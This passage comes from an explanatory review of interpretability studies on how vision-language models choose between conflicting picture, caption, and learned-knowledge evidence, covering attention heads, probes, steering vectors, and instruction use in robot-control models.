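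| Qwen2-VL 7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

LLaVA-NeXT 7B followed the text about as often when the text was true (86.3%) as when it was false. The text preference ratio leaves out answers that match neither the picture nor the text, which helps explain how Qwen2-VL lost 35 points of accuracy even though its text preference was only 29%. Qwen2-VL's preference also varied by task, from 3% for recognising the brand on a web page to 70% for maths problems, so text preference isn't a fixed property of the model.

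Asking Qwen2-VL to focus on the image rather than the text lowered its average preference for the text only from 16.8% to 14.2%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, some with false text, worked much better for LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Its accuracy with false text rose to 71.3%, while its accuracy without text fell by two percentage points.

Models can also favor the picture over the text. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures from five datasets with false captions and asked four 7-billion-parameter models to report what either the picture or the caption showed. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy when asked for the caption than when asked for the picture. Deng and colleagues never asked for the content of the text, so they could not have detected this failure.

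The quality of the picture matters too. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, blurred the pictures they gave to Qwen3-VL 8B.

| Qwen3-VL 8B | Original | Slight blur | Medium blur | Strong blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, picture only | 85.4% | 84.1% | 77.4% | 65.1% |
| With false text: answers matching the picture | 47.3% | 40.0% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| With false text: answers matching the text | 42.2% | 49.3% | 74.0% | 84.7% |

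When the picture was strongly blurred, the model could still answer most questions from it alone, but it almost never followed the picture when the text disagreed. *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) offers an explanation that fits this pattern. In its account, which source the model follows depends on how uncertain it is about each one in the particular case and on a more stable leaning towards one of them.

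### Both answers remain inside the model

A model that answers from the wrong source may still encode the right answer. Hua and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal states of their four models. After the early layers, the probes recovered both the picture's label and the caption's label with high accuracy, whichever one the prompt asked for. Another probe detected whether the picture and caption agreed, with close to 100% accuracy in the final layers.

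The researchers clustered the internal states and checked whether the clusters matched the pictures' labels or the captions' labels more closely. In Qwen2.5-VL, the clusters for Pascal VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, matched whichever source the prompt named, and the model usually answered correctly. For the small pictures of CIFAR-100, the clusters matched the caption even when the prompt asked about the picture, and the model answered those questions correctly only 31% of the time.

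Across models and datasets, accuracy correlated at 0.94 with how much better the last layer's clusters matched the requested source than the other source. This high correlation is not very surprising, because the model computes its answer directly from the last layer, so states that lead to the same answer would be expected to lie close together there.

### Heads that favour the picture or the caption

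Hua and colleagues then multiplied the last-token output of individual attention heads, one at a time, by factors from −10 to 10. Some heads in Qwen2.5-VL promoted the picture's label regardless of which label the prompt specified, and others promoted the caption's. A third type, which they call router heads, promoted whichever label the prompt specified. They identified the heads on Pascal VOC and also tested them on other datasets.

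| Accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL | Picture requested, Pascal VOC | Picture requested, CIFAR-100 | Caption requested, Pascal VOC | Caption requested, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 91.7% | 31.4% | 86.0% | 98.4% |
| Router head × 10 | 95.2% | 40.6% | 92.3% | 97.5% |
| Picture head × 10 | 96.3% | 41.5% | 55.0% | 89.0% |
| Caption head × 10 | 73.5% | 24.5% | 96.3% | 98.8% |

The picture head and the caption head have clearly opposite effects. But strengthening a single head, even to ten times its normal strength, never brought accuracy on CIFAR-100 pictures above 42%, so the preference for captions there must depend on much more than one head.

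Pan and colleagues searched for heads that could push the answer in both directions. Let $\Delta$ be the log-probability of the picture's answer minus that of the text's answer when the two conflict. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output from a run with only the picture ($V$) or only the text ($T$), and scored the head by

$$C_h=\mathbb E\Big[\min\big(\max(0,\,\Delta_{h\leftarrow V}-\Delta),\;\max(0,\,\Delta-\Delta_{h\leftarrow T})\big)\Big]$$

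Suppose $\Delta$ is −1. If the picture-only output raises it to 0.5 and the text-only output lowers it to −1.8, the effects are 1.5 and 0.8, and the head scores 0.8, the smaller of the two. A head that helps only one source scores zero. The high-scoring heads were in much the same places whether the researchers used about ten examples or many more. The researchers could shift the answers in either direction by increasing these heads' attention to one source and reducing it to the other.

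### Where the instruction takes effect

Information from a prompt such as "answer from the text" has to reach the components that select the answer. In *Instruction Anchor*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) blocked attention between groups of tokens in Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 8B. The models became much less likely to follow the instruction when its tokens couldn't attend to the picture or text, but blocking the generated tokens from attending to the picture or text had little effect. The words that named the source mattered, while those that specified the answer's format hardly did, so proximity to the answer alone doesn't explain the effect.

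With the logit lens, Zhang and colleagues found that the instruction's tokens favoured neither answer in the early layers. In the deep layers, these tokens favoured the model's eventual answer in over 95% of cases.

Silencing the 40 heads that contributed most to this shift, about 5% of the total, made the model abandon the requested text in about 60% of the cases it had previously got right, while silencing random heads had little effect. Silencing 30 heads left the score on reading text in pictures unchanged and lowered the score on a broad knowledge test by only 1.4 points, which is good evidence that the heads' role in this shift is separable from these other abilities. However, the heads for following the text were largely different from those for following the picture, and silencing only the shared ones had almost no effect, so the model doesn't seem to have a single general mechanism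 for choosing between the two.

False premises are a harder case, because the prompt doesn't name a source to trust. In *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026), Jiang, Wu and colleagues studied questions that assume something untrue, such as that the picture contains an object it doesn't. In five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they replaced each attention head's activity with its activity from a run with a neutral question. This showed whether the head normally pushed the answer towards the false premise or away from it.

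The total push towards the false premise was about 1.5 times as strong as the push against it, and was spread more widely across heads. The top five heads accounted for 14% of the push towards the premise, compared with 27% of the push against it. Removing the heads that pushed most strongly towards the premise reduced the share of answers that accepted it by between 5 percentage points (Qwen3-VL) and 26 (InternVL3), while removing random heads changed little. InternVL3 still accepted 43% of the false premises after its strongest heads were removed, so other components must contribute.

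### A blue strawberry

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025, *Pixels Versus Priors*) studied conflicts between pictures and learned knowledge. They collected pictures of objects with a typical colour, on white backgrounds. They then changed each object's hue but kept its texture and shading. For a second task, they resized pairs of objects so that, for example, a fly appeared larger than a strawberry. The dataset has 575 altered pictures for colour and 877 for size.

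Researchers asked three 7-billion-parameter models either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" The second question is about general knowledge, but an altered picture often changed the models' answer to it.

| Accuracy on colour | "This", altered picture | "Most", normal picture | "Most", altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 84.2% | 37.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 83.7% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
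| Janus-Pro | 82.6% | 84.5% | 43.3% |

Golovanevsky and colleagues used the logit lens to track the two answers through the layers of LLaVA-NeXT. When the prompt said "most", the probability of "red" rose in the middle-to-late layers, then "blue" overtook it near the end. They say that models generally start from learned knowledge and later override it with visual evidence. But the leading answer changed in only 25% of colour questions for Qwen2-VL and 11% for Janus-Pro, compared with 58% for LLaVA-NeXT.

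They also built a steering vector by subtracting the last token's average state for "most" from its average state for "this", using the same altered pictures. Adding the vector over several middle-to-late layers, such as layers 16 to 19 in LLaVA-NeXT, changed an average of 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the learned property to the visible one. Subtracting it changed only 53% of colour answers and 42% of size answers from the visible property to the learned one. These figures are for the most effective layers, and the vectors come from the same dataset as the test questions, so success rates might be lower on new pictures.

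### Heads that bring in learned knowledge

Steering models back towards learned knowledge is difficult, which suggests that the two answers don't have equal standing. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, investigated this with the same altered colours in five models of 3 to 10 billion parameters. They kept only pictures for which the model gave the visible colour when asked about "this" object and the usual colour when asked what colour it "usually" is. They then swapped the attention heads' outputs between the two prompts and selected the heads whose swaps had unusually large effects.

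Silencing the 8 to 24 heads per model that carried the difference changed 68 to 96% of the knowledge answers but only 0.8 to 7.5% of the visual ones. A few of these heads, in the late layers, directly promoted particular colour words. Most instead affected the answer indirectly, apparently by changing what information reached the last token. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, these heads moved attention between the picture and the text. In PaliGemma their attention hardly changed, so the difference must have been in the representations they read.

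Lietzow and colleagues conclude that vision is the default and that a small circuit has to override it. The asymmetry is large, but their search method was biased towards this result because it compared two runs that had the same picture and differed only in the prompt. Heads that read the colour from the picture might do the same thing in both runs, so the search could miss them. When the researchers varied the picture instead, silencing the selected heads changed up to 41% of visual answers. The circuit is also small partly because they selected heads using a cut-off at two standard deviations, which picks out about 5% of any bell-shaped distribution.

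The circuit extends beyond colour. A new search on 17 to 33 more unusual pictures per model, such as a snowplow clearing sand, recovered most of the same heads. Silencing the heads from the new search changed 38 to 59% of knowledge answers and 4 to 14% of visual ones.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, found heads that favour the picture. They showed LLaVA-NeXT 7B and Gemma 3 12B scenes such as a wolf howling at the sun and had them complete "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78% without the picture. Adding the picture lowered that to 17% and raised "sun" to 26%. The researchers selected the 20 heads that most favoured the usual answer and the 20 that most favoured the visible one, then adjusted the first group's attention to the text and the second group's attention to the picture. Depending on the direction of the adjustment,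 LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual answer in 16% to 74% of cases, compared with 27% normally. Adjusting 100 random heads made little difference.

Reducing the picture heads' attention to the image didn't affect accuracy on a standard test of whether an object is present, but removing the image entirely reduced it to chance. These heads are therefore not necessary for ordinary object recognition. Ortu and colleagues adjusted both groups of heads together when steering, however, so the steering result doesn't show how much each group contributed.

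### A few heads or a shifting balance?

These experiments support a limited form of modularity. Small groups of heads can change whether the model answers from the picture or the text, and in some tests removing them leaves other abilities intact. But the strength of the competing evidence comes from many parts of the model. Suppose a picture adds 3.0 to the score of its answer and a caption adds 2.8 to the score of another. If blurring reduces the picture's contribution to 2.5, the model gives the caption's answer, even though no head has changed its function. This would explain why a blur that lowers accuracy by 20 points when the model is given only the picture can almost eliminate answers based on the picture when a caption contradicts it.

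The attention heads involved also differ with the task. Models use largely different heads to follow the text than to follow the picture, and resistance to a false premise is concentrated in fewer heads than the tendency to accept it. The studies used different models, prompts and rules for selecting heads, so their results don't show whether the heads that resolve conflicts between picture and caption also resolve conflicts between picture and learned knowledge.

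### Instructions and scenes in robot control

A vision-language-action model controls a robot by passing camera pictures and an instruction through a VLM, then using an added module to turn the result into movements. The scene alone may suggest what to do, so the model could succeed without using the instruction. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tests whether $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T N1.7 use it, with 10,000 steps from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks. Wulff and Cangelosi replaced words with synonyms or more general terms, reversed directions such as "left", named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. They then measured how restoring the original activity in each layer changed the error in the predicted movement.

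Reversing directions or leaving the instruction empty strongly affected both models. Naming an absent object had surprisingly little effect, and in GR00T it mattered about as much as using a synonym. This may be because the scene already shows which objects the robot could handle, but not whether it should use the left or the right plate.

The instruction therefore influences the robot's movements, though perhaps not enough to determine what it does. Wulff and Cangelosi cite Grant and colleagues (2026), who found that after fine-tuning, such models behave almost identically without an instruction if they receive the original visual activity. The two results are compatible because a movement can change slightly without changing whether the task succeeds.

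The important layers also differed between the models. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the early layers, near those where the movement module takes in information from the VLM. The pattern in $\pi_{0.5}$ is less certain. Wulff and Cangelosi estimated most effects from gradients and checked some by patching. The two measures correlated at 0.95 in GR00T but only 0.09 in $\pi_{0.5}$, where they had opposite signs for reversed directions.

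Errors were measured against the original demonstration, even when the altered instruction called for a different movement. If "left" was changed to "right", a model that correctly went right would have a large error, and so would a model whose movements the change had merely disrupted.
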